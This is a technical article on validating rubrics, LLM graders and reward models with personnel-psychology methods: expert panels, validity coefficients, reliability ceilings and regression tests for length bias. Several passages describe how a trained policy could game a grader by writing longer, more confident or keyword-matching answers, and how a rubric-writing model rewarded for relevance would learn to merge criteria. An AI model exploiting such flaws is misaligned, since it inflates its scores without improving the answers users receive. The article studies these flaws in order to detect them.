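Relevance, one of the 17 measures, improved when the rubric got worse. The simulated experts list the task's objectives and rate how well each criterion serves each objective. Each criterion's ratings are added up, weighted by the importance of the objectives, and relevance is the average of these totals across the criteria.

Suppose the medication question has two equally important objectives, naming the interaction and telling the patient what to do. If the rubric has one criterion for each objective, each criterion has a relevance of 0.5 because it serves one objective fully and the other not at all. The average is therefore 0.5. If a single criterion, "names the interaction and says what to do", replaces them, it serves both objectives, so its relevance and the average are both 1.0.

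The requirements are the same as before, but an answer that names the interaction and gives no instruction no longer has a clear score. One grader might pass it and another fail it. In the experiment, relevance kept rising as Sonnet merged more criteria. A model trained to write rubrics and rewarded for average relevance would learn to write long compound criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

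The researchers made 105 further rubric versions by shifting weight away from core criteria without changing the text. Sixteen of the 17 measures did not change, and the exception was the only one whose formula uses the points. The three separate weight statistics also changed. At the mildest level of damage, the average correlation between points and votes fell from 0.19 to −0.52.

No one has yet shown that repairing these faults leads to better-trained models. The paper says the obvious next experiment is to train policies on rewards from clean and damaged rubrics and compare what they learn.

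### Whether simulated experts can replace a panel

All of these votes came from language models, including those behind the finding about backward weights. The paper reports no comparison with a human panel, but it does report that three other models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, produced similar falls in the ratio when they rescored the hackable, rigid and misaligned versions. This rules out a quirk of GPT-5.5 but not a mistake that the models share, which could well happen if they learned from similar text. The paper cites Dhole and Agichtein's warning that agreement between judges is not validity.

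The closest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, had ten psychology graduate students rate items with Lawshe's ratio and compared the results with those of language models that represent each item's meaning as a list of numbers and match it to a personality trait. The students did better on items that describe behavior, which most rubric criteria resemble, and the models did better on items made of short descriptive phrases. But the models did not play the role of experts or judge what a job requires, so the result is weak evidence about simulated pharmacists.

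Simulated panels also undermine the statistics. The minimum votes in Lawshe's method are calculated on the assumption that experts vote independently. If one model writes all five profiles and casts all five votes, the panel may be closer to one opinion repeated five times. If the five votes always matched, random voting would produce a unanimous "essential" half the time, compared with 3% of the time for independent votes. The profiles for a review of ambulance records about heart attacks included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor, but it is unknown whether the model's votes vary as those people's votes would.

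A developer could test simulated votes fairly cheaply by having pharmacists vote on perhaps 20 rubrics and comparing the results. The simulated votes would need to match the pharmacists' votes as closely as two groups of pharmacists match each other. Until someone does this, simulated votes seem reasonable for finding obvious problems in a draft, such as a criterion that counts keywords, but they are weak grounds for telling a professional that the points in a rubric are wrong.

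### Whether helpfulness is a trait

Even a panel of real experts can support only some kinds of criteria. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures rule out relying on content evidence for traits. This rule would cover "helpfulness" only if helpfulness is a trait, which is debatable.

The argument against treating helpfulness as a trait is that a grader scores a piece of work. The objection in the Guidelines is to inferences about mental processes, and a grader can see whether an answer names an interaction without inferring what the model was thinking. On this view, "helpful" is shorthand for a list of things that a good answer contains.

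But helpfulness also depends on how an answer affects the reader. Two answers can contain the same facts while only one leads the patient to put the second packet back on the shelf. Experts who read the answers have to guess at that effect, and they may rely on tone. Almost any panel would also vote unanimously for the criterion "the answer is helpful", because everyone agrees that answers should be helpful. Its ratio would be 1.0, but it would give a grader no information about what to reward.

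The Guidelines let an employer use content evidence for a skill or ability if the employer defines it by observable parts of the work and shows that it is necessary for important tasks. A developer can do the same by replacing "helpful" with the lines of the medication specification, so that experts can judge each line. The total can still be called "helpfulness" as long as everyone understands that it means this list, for this job. If the developer claims that a high total shows the assistant is helpful in general, that is again a claim about a trait and needs evidence about outcomes.

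Psychologists disagree about how strict to be. Fisher, Milane and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Critical Examination of Content Validity Evidence and Personality Testing* that the Guidelines conflict with the *Standards* and the SIOP *Principles*, which accept content evidence without excluding traits. Some researchers consider content evidence especially useful for personality tests when samples are small or no reliable measure of performance exists. Developers of graders often lack such a measure, but that doesn't make expert approval of the word "helpful" more informative. The Guidelines' stricter rule is safer for graders because the features that raters confuse with helpfulness are the easiest for a policy to produce.

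### When the rubric is sound and the grader is not

All of these checks examine the rubric, but the policy trains on the scores, and a vote on the criteria cannot reveal errors in how a grader applies them. Suppose the pharmacists have approved every line of a rubric that gives 6 of its 10 points for naming the interaction. When answers fail to name it, an LLM grader wrongly awards the 6 points to 30% of those that sound confident and 5% of those that sound hesitant. For these answers, a confident tone is worth an average of 1.5 points, although the rubric never mentions tone.

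Aich and colleagues separate the rubric from the grader. They argue that a bad rubric and a bad grader could look the same in earlier studies, which judged rubrics by how well graders agreed or how much trained models improved. Separating the two helps a developer decide which to fix, but both have to work. Under the Guidelines, employers who rely on content evidence should likewise estimate, where feasible, how reliable the scores are. For a grader, this means having it score the same answers several times. The scores could be consistent but wrong, so a developer also needs to edit answers and see which changes affect the score.

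A reward model trained on preferences has no written criteria to review, which is a more basic problem. Reviewers can inspect three other things instead.

The raters' instructions are the most accessible source. Pharmacists could vote on each instruction as they would on a criterion, and a line such as "prefer detailed answers" would stand out. But the instructions show only what the developer asked for, not whether the raters followed them.

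The preference data are closer to what the model learned. The developer can repeat the check for missing content here by counting the comparisons that bear on each line of the specification. If only 40 of 100,000 pairs involve a drug interaction, the model has had little chance to learn that naming one matters. Pharmacists can also re-judge a sample of the pairs. Their most useful finding would be how often the raters chose a longer or more confident answer that was wrong.

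A developer can also try to infer the criteria behind the choices in preference data. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this to produce general criteria for reward modeling. It was one of the sources of machine-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues used to develop their list of faults. In a simple version, a language model reads many pairs of responses and suggests why the chosen ones won. The developer then tests how well the suggested criteria predict choices in pairs the model has not seen, and estimates how much each criterion counts.

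The pharmacists could vote on the recovered criteria. The developer could then correlate the votes with the estimated weights, just as they would correlate votes with points for a written rubric. A criterion with a large weight but only one vote out of ten would be a strong candidate for an incidental feature. None of the studies described here had human experts vote on recovered criteria.

The developer would need to read the recovered list cautiously, because "more complete" and "longer" often pick the same winner, and the list could name one when the other determined the raters' choices. The criteria also describe the raters' choices, and the reward model may have learned different criteria. To describe the model more directly, the developer can have it score new pairs of responses and recover criteria from its choices. If the resulting list predicts 80% of those choices, the pharmacists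 will have reviewed a partial description of the model, and the other 20% could depend on features that nobody has named.

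## Checking scores against outcomes

Pharmacists can confirm by reading a rubric that it covers the job, but they can't tell from it whether patients do better with the answers that score highest. To find out, a developer needs an outcome criterion (an independent measure of real performance) and a set of answers with both a score and a measured outcome. The calculations are short, but finding an outcome worth predicting is much harder, and most studies of graders are weakest at this step.

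### Two study designs and one number

In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires without regard to the scores, and measures performance months later. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current employees and compares their scores with how well they work now. A concurrent study is quicker, but current employees differ from applicants because the employer has already turned away some weak candidates, and the people who stayed have learned things on the job that may raise their scores.

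The pharmacy chain in the medication example could use either design. In a predictive study, the grader would score each new answer, the chain would send answers regardless of score, and staff would call patients a week later to ask what they did. A pharmacist would have to hold back dangerous answers, so the study would lose some of the worst ones. In a concurrent study, the chain would run the grader on old answers whose results it already knows. This design works better for answers than for employees, because an old answer hasn't changed since the patient read it. But the records contain only answers that the chain chose to send, and an earlier model may have written them.

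Psychologists usually summarize the result as a validity coefficient, the correlation between scores and outcomes. It is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when outcomes rise with scores in a perfect straight line. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which examines how the US military measures job performance, gives an invented example with 400 people and a coefficient of 0.40, which would not be unusual in practice.

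| Test score | Unacceptable work | Adequate | Above average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (100 people) | 47% | 40% | 11% | 2% |
| Middle (200 people) | 8% | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| High (100 people) | 2% | 53% | 30% | 15% |

This test is good at screening out people who would do unacceptable work but much worse at finding the best, since only 15% of high scorers do superior work. A grader with the same coefficient would have the same strength and weakness.

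For a reward model, the developer should calculate the correlation between scores and outcomes separately for each question, then average the results, because the model's scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same question. Suppose answers about storing tablets get high scores and rarely cause trouble, while answers about drug interactions get low scores and often cause trouble. Scores and outcomes would then correlate across the whole set even if the model ranked the answers to each question at random.

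### Correcting for noisy outcomes and missing scores

Suppose the grader's scores correlate 0.40 with pharmacists' ratings of how useful each answer is. The pharmacists don't fully agree with one another. When two of them rate the same answers independently, their ratings correlate 0.64, which is the reliability of a single pharmacist's rating. Random error in the ratings pulls the observed coefficient down, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without that error:

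corrected validity = observed validity / √(criterion reliability) = 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.50

The corrected figure estimates how well the scores would match the average rating of a very large panel, but the correction does not improve the grader. The corrected figure also depends on the reliability estimate, and will be too high if that estimate is too low. If the true reliability were 0.80, the corrected figure would be 0.45. A developer should therefore report the observed coefficient and the reliability along with the corrected figure.

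One can also divide by the square root of the test's reliability, as the National Research Council does to check whether two measures capture the same thing. Among Navy machinist's mates, a written test of job knowledge correlated 0.43 with a hands-on test. Correcting for a reliability of 0.72 in the hands-on test and an assumed 0.85 in the written test raises the correlation to 0.55. Correcting for the grader's reliability would be wrong for a developer deciding whether to use that grader, because the policy will train on the noisy scores.

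A second correction deals with missing scores. Suppose the chain sends patients only the answers that score in the top half. Its records then cover a narrow band of scores, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is only 0.60 of its value among all answers. This is range restriction, and it usually lowers the correlation. If r is the correlation in the records and U is the full spread divided by the restricted spread (here 1/0.60, or 1.67), the correction is

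corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

A correlation of 0.30 in the records becomes 0.50 / 1.08, or 0.46.

Psychologists routinely used this correction when combining validity studies until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that it had inflated many results. Usually only predictive studies record the spread of scores among all applicants, so analysts took the ratio U from those studies and applied it to concurrent studies too. But in a concurrent study, the employer chose its employees by another method, such as an interview, so the spread on the new test shrinks only to the extent that the two methods' scores correlate. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations between common selection methods much above 0.50. At that level, the correction generally adds less than 10% unless the employer hires only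 about one applicant in ten or fewer. Their revised estimates for most methods were 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier ones, and structured interviews had the highest estimate.

Some critics reply that the revised estimates rest on too many subjective decisions and undervalue tests of mental ability. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, takes the opposite side and calls any use of corrected validities for selection dubious.

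A developer can avoid much of this dispute. The chain still has the answers it didn't send, so it can calculate U directly from their scores. Better still, it can have pharmacists rate a random sample of all the answers, sent and unsent, which removes the restriction. An employer can't do this because it never sees how rejected applicants would have worked. Sampling also avoids the formula's assumption that the relationship among high-scoring answers continues in a straight line below the cutoff, which can't be confirmed from records without low-scoring answers.

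The reassuring finding about concurrent studies may not apply to graders. If the chain selected its answers with one reward model and now wants to validate another trained on similar preference data, the two models' scores could agree far more closely than interview and ability test scores do. Range restriction could then be severe even though the new model played no part in the selection.

### Reliability as a ceiling

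Random error in a grader's scores doesn't correlate with anything, so it limits how well the scores can predict. The highest correlation a study can expect to observe is

maximum validity = √(grader reliability × criterion reliability)

With a reliability of 0.49 for the grader's scores and 0.64 for the pharmacists' ratings, the maximum correlation between them is 0.56, even if both measure exactly the same quality. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so its reliability in this narrow sense is close to 1. An LLM grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, especially if the developer samples its output at random or rewords the instructions.

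The formula gives a correct ceiling only with the right kind of reliability. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu built the answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the grader got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, and its totals correlated 0.92 with the correct totals. Yet its KR-20, a common reliability statistic that needs only one round of marking, was 0.52. If that were the grader's reliability, the ceiling on the correlation would be √0.52, or 0.72, well below the observed 0.92.

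KR-20 measures whether answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others. Zhu put a random subset of the items into each answer, so the tendency was weak by design. The correct verdicts, which contain no errors, also gave a KR-20 of 0.52. In simulations that held the grader's error rate at 4.7%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 only by changing how much the answers differed in overall quality. A medication rubric would raise the same problem, because an answer that names a drug interaction may or may not be easy to read. To measure the grader's error, a developer needs either known correct verdicts or repeated scores for the same answers, collected while varying whatever will vary in use, such as the wording of the instructions.

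High reliability permits high validity but doesn't guarantee it. A grader that called every pair of answers a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Usami, Hara and colleagues tested consistency and usefulness separately in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). They gave two LLM graders 102 pairs of identical answers from a public benchmark, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict one. Neither grader chose one copy over the other in any pair. The researchers then paired each answer with one that the benchmark classes as worse. With the neutral prompt, the graders chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With the strict prompt, they chose it 59% and 79% of the time, counting ties as misses.

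Usami and colleagues required the lower confidence limit to reach 75%. Both strict results fell short, one by only half a percentage point. In a larger test with 485 new tasks, another grader passed both checks overall, but with the strict prompt it agreed with the benchmark on only 58 of the 154 tasks about following precise instructions. A grader can do well on average and still fail on one part of a job, so the pharmacy chain would want a separate coefficient for questions that may involve an emergency.

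### Choosing the outcome

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of a selection program. The pharmacy chain's ultimate criterion might be that patients take their medicines safely for as long as they need them. No study can measure that in full, so every study uses a substitute. The substitute may leave out important parts of performance, which is called criterion deficiency, or be affected by something other than performance, which is called criterion contamination. A patient's rating of an answer has both faults, because most patients can't tell whether a dose is correct, and a kind tone may raise the rating even when the dose is wrong.

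Contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant feature also raises the test score. The National Research Council raises this problem with using a written test of job knowledge to validate a written aptitude test. Both favor people who are good with written language, so they would correlate partly for that reason. Similarly, grader scores and human ratings can correlate partly because both favor longer responses.

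Imagine a set of answers in which usefulness and length are unrelated. The grader's scores correlate 0.3 with usefulness and 0.6 with length, while human ratings correlate 0.5 with each. If scores and ratings have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.45

The developer would report a validity of 0.45, although the scores correlate only 0.30 with usefulness. Two-thirds of the reported figure comes from length. Correcting for unreliable ratings would inflate the figure further, from 0.45 to 0.56 if the reliability is 0.64. Raters who share a preference for longer answers agree with one another more, so that preference counts toward their reliability.

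*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures how LLM graders react to edited claims, but it also tests how well surface form alone predicts the labels that researchers use to validate graders. Simple predictors were trained to guess which of two responses the label favored, using only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters. They were right for 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the pairs in both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Random guessing would give 50%. The paper describes this as 55% to 67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and has no comparable figure.

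The RewardBench result shows how a control for length can backfire. RewardBench tried to keep the preferred response from being the longer one, but in the released data the preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. A reward model biased toward short answers would gain from this. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because it includes each response in three styles and compares them in every combination, which keeps style from tracking the right answer.

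The MT-Bench figure is harder to interpret. Voters may have preferred responses simply for being long and well formatted, or the better responses may have been longer because they contained more. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a grader that matches 70% of the votes outperforms a predictor that uses only surface patterns by less than three percentage points. These patterns seem largely specific to each set. Predictors trained on one set did much worse on another, although only two of the 20 combinations had labels similar enough for the researchers to try.

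### What studies of graders have compared

The most direct comparison of a reward model's scores with real users' behavior is a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji, or love reaction, to a message, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then used it to score responses to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for love reactions. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions when users tried each version in a live experiment.

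With only ten versions, the correlation is quite uncertain. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.83 here, with a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3), or 0.38. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.09 to 2.57, which converts back to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.99. This assumes the versions are independent, but successive versions of one chatbot probably have a lot in common, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Even a correlation of 0.80 would help the researchers decide whether to release a new version.

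The result is much weaker evidence that the model can choose well between responses to the same message. Averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels out most of the noise, so average scores can follow average reactions closely even if individual scores predict reactions poorly. For single messages, Han and colleagues report that a message with a love reaction outscored one without 85% of the time. But those messages came from different conversations, and love reactions are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the model could do fairly well just by recognizing the type of conversation.

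There is also little reason to treat a love reaction as a measure of usefulness. The researchers chose it partly because it correlates with continued use. When the share of love reactions on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, which is the difference between a 50% chance and a 52% chance. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give love reactions and to keep using it. Users often add a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

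Personnel psychologists would call the love reaction contaminated, because it picks up warmth and farewells, and deficient, because it misses accuracy. Length correlated only 0.10 with the reward model's scores, so it is not the problem. A pharmacy chain would learn almost nothing from the score about whether its answers are safe. Han and colleagues say developers should use the score only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

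*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of tasks in which a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. A reward model's accuracy on these tasks is a concurrent validity result, with the benchmark's labels as the outcome. To test whether that accuracy carries over to practical use, the researchers had a language model write 16 responses to each question from seven existing tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions, and selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated 0.87 with performance on the seven tests. This is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n, at least for tasks like these. Chen and colleagues found that some of the benchmark's labels can be recovered from surface form alone, but evidently not enough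 of them to stop benchmark accuracy from predicting performance on the seven tests.

The same benchmark scores were less useful for choosing a reward model for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy. Very low scores did go with worse policies, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. When the reward model and the policy had started from different models, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. The policy also did worse when the two were trained on mismatched prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

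Preference Proxy Evaluations, an earlier benchmark by Frick and colleagues, compares reward models with two kinds of outcome, human preferences and correct answers. Frick and colleagues also looked at what happened when developers trained policies on the rewards. According to Malik and colleagues, the correctness part reuses prompts from existing tests. If researchers also use those tests to measure the outcome, part of any correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes may come from the shared questions. RewardBench 2 uses mostly unpublished prompts to avoid this.

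Predictor and outcome overlap even more in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. In each pair of responses, one is written to meet a user's personal criteria and the other to avoid them. To check the benchmark, the researchers ranked six reward models by their accuracy on it, then by the quality of the responses that resulted from using them in best-of-16 and in training. An LLM grader judged quality by the same personal criteria used to build the benchmark.

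This overlap should push the correlations up, yet they were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Putting six models in random order would give 0.37 or more about one time in four. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs or more. That makes each model's accuracy fairly certain, but the correlation still uses only six models. Their benchmark did better than two older ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but the data can't establish that it predicts anything.

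*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason accuracy may not predict training results. In reinforcement learning, the push toward or away from a response depends on how far its score is from the average score of the policy's other responses. Suppose one reward model gives three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers identically, so best-of-3 returns the same one, but the second model provides very little push in training. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to improve a policy, which grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this bound tenfold.

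They also tested the idea by treating a strong existing reward model as the true measure of quality and making a copy that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The copy was perfectly accurate by definition, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true quality correlated 0.83 with the variance of the scores and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

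The experiment included only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and "true quality" was itself a reward model's score, so it shows the mechanism but doesn't measure how much it matters for real usefulness. Razin and colleagues also prove that one reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, which might help explain the effect of lineage. A validity coefficient cannot detect that scores are too close together, because shrinking all the gaps by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. Developers who plan to train on a grader's scores should also report how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses to each prompt. Accuracy still matters, because a policy that learns quickly from wrong scores gets worse quickly. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is the best choice regardless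 of how far apart its scores are.

### Outcomes that depend less on taste

Every outcome has gaps, but some are much less open to length and tone than a preference vote is.

| Outcome | What it may leave out | What else may affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Errors that raters can't detect | Length, formatting, tone |
| Unit tests | Anything without a test, such as readable code | Code written to fit the tests |
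| Expert checks | The effect on the reader | Style, if experts give an overall impression |
| Delayed results for users | Harm that is rare or slow to appear | The user's situation, advice from elsewhere |

Unit tests run a program and compare its output with the correct result, so tone doesn't affect the score. They suit work that software can check, and their main weakness is deficiency, which means they miss some of what makes a response good. RewardBench 2 uses similar checks for instructions such as answering without the letter "u". A response could follow that rule and still be terrible, so Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that following it hadn't spoiled the response. Few requirements for medication answers have such a test. Software that searched for "once a week" in an answer about methotrexate would also accept "don't take it just once a week".

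For most medication answers, then, the practical outcome is a check by pharmacists. Evidence from the military suggests that this check should not be an overall rating. In nine Army jobs, ratings of soldiers' performance correlated only 0.18 to 0.28 with hands-on tests, while written tests of job knowledge correlated 0.35 to 0.57 with them. The National Research Council notes that raters tend to give one general impression however detailed the form is, and that personal liking affects it. Ratings may also reflect effort and discipline, which a hands-on test misses, so the low correlations are not all error. But a pharmacist who checks whether the answer gives the right dose has less room for a general impression than one who rates its quality from 1 to 5. The pharmacists should also not see the grader's scores, and the answers' formatting should be removed if the job doesn't need it.

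Delayed results come closest to the real goal. The chain could find out whether patients took the right dose, called again with the same question or needed emergency care. Many other things influence these results, so their correlation with the quality of any one answer may be tiny. The chain would need about 20,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.02, but only about 85 for a correlation of 0.30. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep returning, are much harder to model than reactions to a message.

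The chain could therefore validate the grader against pharmacists' checks on a few hundred answers, and use follow-up calls to a larger group of patients to test the checks themselves. The calls would show whether people who received answers that the pharmacists passed made fewer dosing mistakes than people who received answers with minor faults. If a large enough study found no difference, the chain would need a better outcome measure before it could conclude anything about the grader.

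## Testing statistically whether length, style or tone is overpaid

Once the pharmacy chain has pharmacists' checks on a few hundred answers, it can test whether long, formatted or confident answers get higher scores than their quality justifies. Psychologists have a standard regression for the closely related problem of whether a hiring test predicts performance equally well for different groups of people.

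### Putting a feature where psychologists put a group

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if predictions based on its scores are consistently too high or too low for that group. Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two of them, the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted equally well for both groups. At the third, it predicted better results for Black students than they got, so Cleary judged it slightly biased in their favor.

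A developer can use a feature of the response in place of the group:

quality = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × feature + b3 × score × feature

Here quality is the pharmacists' rating, and the feature is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. Answers should be classed as long or short by comparison with other answers to the same question, because some questions need more words. If b2 and b3 are both zero, a given score predicts the same quality for long and short answers.

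Suppose an LLM grader and the pharmacists both use a scale from 0 to 10, b3 is close to zero, and the fit is

quality = 1.4 + 0.8 × score − 0.5 × long

A short answer that scores 7 then has an expected quality of 7.0, while a long answer with the same score has an expected quality of 6.5. Given a long answer that scores 7.4 and a short one that scores 7.0, best-of-n returns the long one, even though its expected quality is 6.8 and the short answer's is 7.0.

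A nonzero b3 would mean that the gap depends on the score. Suppose b3 is −0.1 and the developer first subtracts 7 from every score, so that b2 gives the gap at a score of 7. The gap is then 0.5 points at a score of 7, 0.3 at 5 and 0.7 at 9. That would be bad for best-of-n, because it picks from the top of the range, where the gap is largest.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst fits the regression with the score alone, then adds the feature, then the product term, and compares how much of the variation in the outcome each version explains. Differences in slope (b3) are very hard to detect. Aguinis and colleagues recalculated the power of an earlier study of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, in which the test correlated 0.15 and 0.10 with performance ratings. The study had only about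 a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Finding no significant b3 in a few hundred answers would therefore give the chain little evidence that the slopes are the same.

### Why the reverse regression can disagree

The chain could also take answers that the pharmacists rated equally and see whether the long ones got higher scores:

score = a0 + a1 × quality + a2 × long

A positive a2 suggests that the grader gives length too much weight. A positive a2 can occur without a negative b2, and vice versa, because scores and ratings both contain random error.

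A grader that ignores length can still produce a negative b2. In a hypothetical case, its score is true quality plus random error, and 80% of the variation in scores among answers of similar length reflects quality. Short answers have an average quality of 7.0, and long ones average 4.5 because many of them ramble. Few long answers have a quality as high as 7, so a long answer that scores 7 has probably been scored too high by chance. The best estimate of its quality is 6.5, a fifth of the way from 7 back to 4.5. A short answer that scores 7 needs no correction because 7 is already the average for short answers. The fitted equation above gives the same two estimates when b2 is −0.5.

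More generally, let D be the average quality of long answers minus that of short ones, r the reliability of the scores among answers of similar length, and p the extra points that the grader gives for length at equal quality. Then

b2 = D(1 − r) − r × p

With r at 0.8, very different graders produce the same b2 of −0.5:

| Average quality of long answers, compared with short ones | Extra points for length at equal quality |
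|---|---|
| 2.5 lower | 0 |
| The same | 0.63 |
| 1.0 higher | 0.88 |

The psychologist Roger Millsap proved the general result in 1997 and returned to it in *Invariance in Measurement and Prediction Revisited* (2007). *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) explains that, as a result, if two groups differ in the quality a test measures, the test can't both measure that quality in the same way and predict outcomes equally well in both groups, except in some unusual cases. In the last row of the table, where long answers are better by a point, a grader would have to give them an undeserved quarter of a point to bring b2 to zero and pass Cleary's test.

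Borsboom and colleagues would therefore define bias by whether scores differ at equal quality. Which definition suits a grader depends on how the developer uses the scores. A developer choosing among finished answers wants the best estimate of quality given the score and the length, which Cleary's regression provides. In training, a policy can raise its score by making an answer longer without making it better, so the extra points that longer answers get at equal quality matter more.

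The reverse regression estimates those extra points only if the quality ratings are accurate. If they have reliability q among answers of similar length, and the raters have no bias about length themselves, then

a2 = p + D(1 − q)

When long answers are a point better and q is 0.64, a grader that doesn't reward length gets an a2 of 0.36 and appears to over-reward it. In the same situation, noise in the scores raises b2 and makes the grader appear to under-reward length. The chain should therefore run both regressions. If b2 is clearly negative and a2 clearly positive, noise alone can't explain the result, provided the errors in scores and ratings are independent. If the regressions disagree, the chain needs better measurements before it can draw a conclusion. Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that, in general,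 studies using only observed measures cannot usually establish whether a test is biased.

A bigger sample makes this kind of false finding more likely. Aguinis and colleagues work through a case in which an unbiased test has a reliability of 0.80 and the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation. The usual significance test should wrongly find bias 5% of the time, but it does so 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500. By the same formula, it would wrongly find bias almost every time with 10,000 graded answers.

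Comparing error rates has the same problem. Suppose the chain sends every answer that scores above 7. Even if the grader ignores length, poor answers will make up a larger share of the long answers sent than of the short ones, because fewer of the long answers were good to begin with. Borsboom and colleagues prove that a test can measure two groups identically and still have different error rates for each.

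### What the correlation with length has meant in practice

No published study appears to have run Cleary's full regression on a grader, but several have related scores to length while partly accounting for quality. They suggest that a raw correlation between scores and length is weak evidence of whether a grader gives too much credit for length.

*Play Favorites* (2025) comes closest to the reverse regression. LLM graders rated longer responses higher, but this association effectively disappeared once the researchers added human reference scores to the model. The human scores must have risen with length too, so noise in them should have made the graders appear to over-reward length at least slightly. The absence of this effect is fairly good evidence that the graders rewarded length no more than people did, though people may have rewarded it too much.

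The human raters in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) may have given too much credit for length. Their essay scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, while those of 18 language models had a median correlation of 0.42. The median model scored the longest fifth of essays 0.78 points lower than the humans did, and the shortest fifth 0.52 points higher. Part of this difference is unrelated to length, because the models' scores were bunched in the middle of the scale, with 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Any essay with a very high human score would therefore seem to be scored too low by the models. A developer who subtracts human scores from grader scores and plots the difference against length should first rescale both sets to the same spread.

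*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the reliability of LLM ratings, recommends the same subtraction as a final check. It demonstrates the check on simulated ratings of language learners' requests, with a length bias built into the simulation. The check detected a bias of 0.23 scale points per standard deviation of length, which five earlier steps on reliability and agreement had all missed.

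*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six graders, with median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But when the researchers compared whole answer sheets, the three long ones averaged 0.868 and the three short ones averaged 0.875, even though the long ones were about 2.3 times as long. They conclude that longer answers to a question scored higher because they met more of the rubric's criteria. That seems likely, but one model wrote all the long sheets and another wrote all the short ones. If the model that wrote the short sheets also gave better answers, a bonus for length could have canceled its advantage.

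### Subtracting length from the score

Many developers go further and try to remove the effect of length from the results. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval. On this benchmark, an LLM grader compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the grader's choice from the model's identity and the difference in length, among other things, then calculate how often the model would win if that difference were zero. If the regression assigns a model 0.2 for quality and 0.6 for its longer responses, the total is 0.8, which the formula from the first section converts to a 69% win rate. Without the 0.6, the win rate is 55%. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena later made a similar adjustment for length, headers, bold text and lists.

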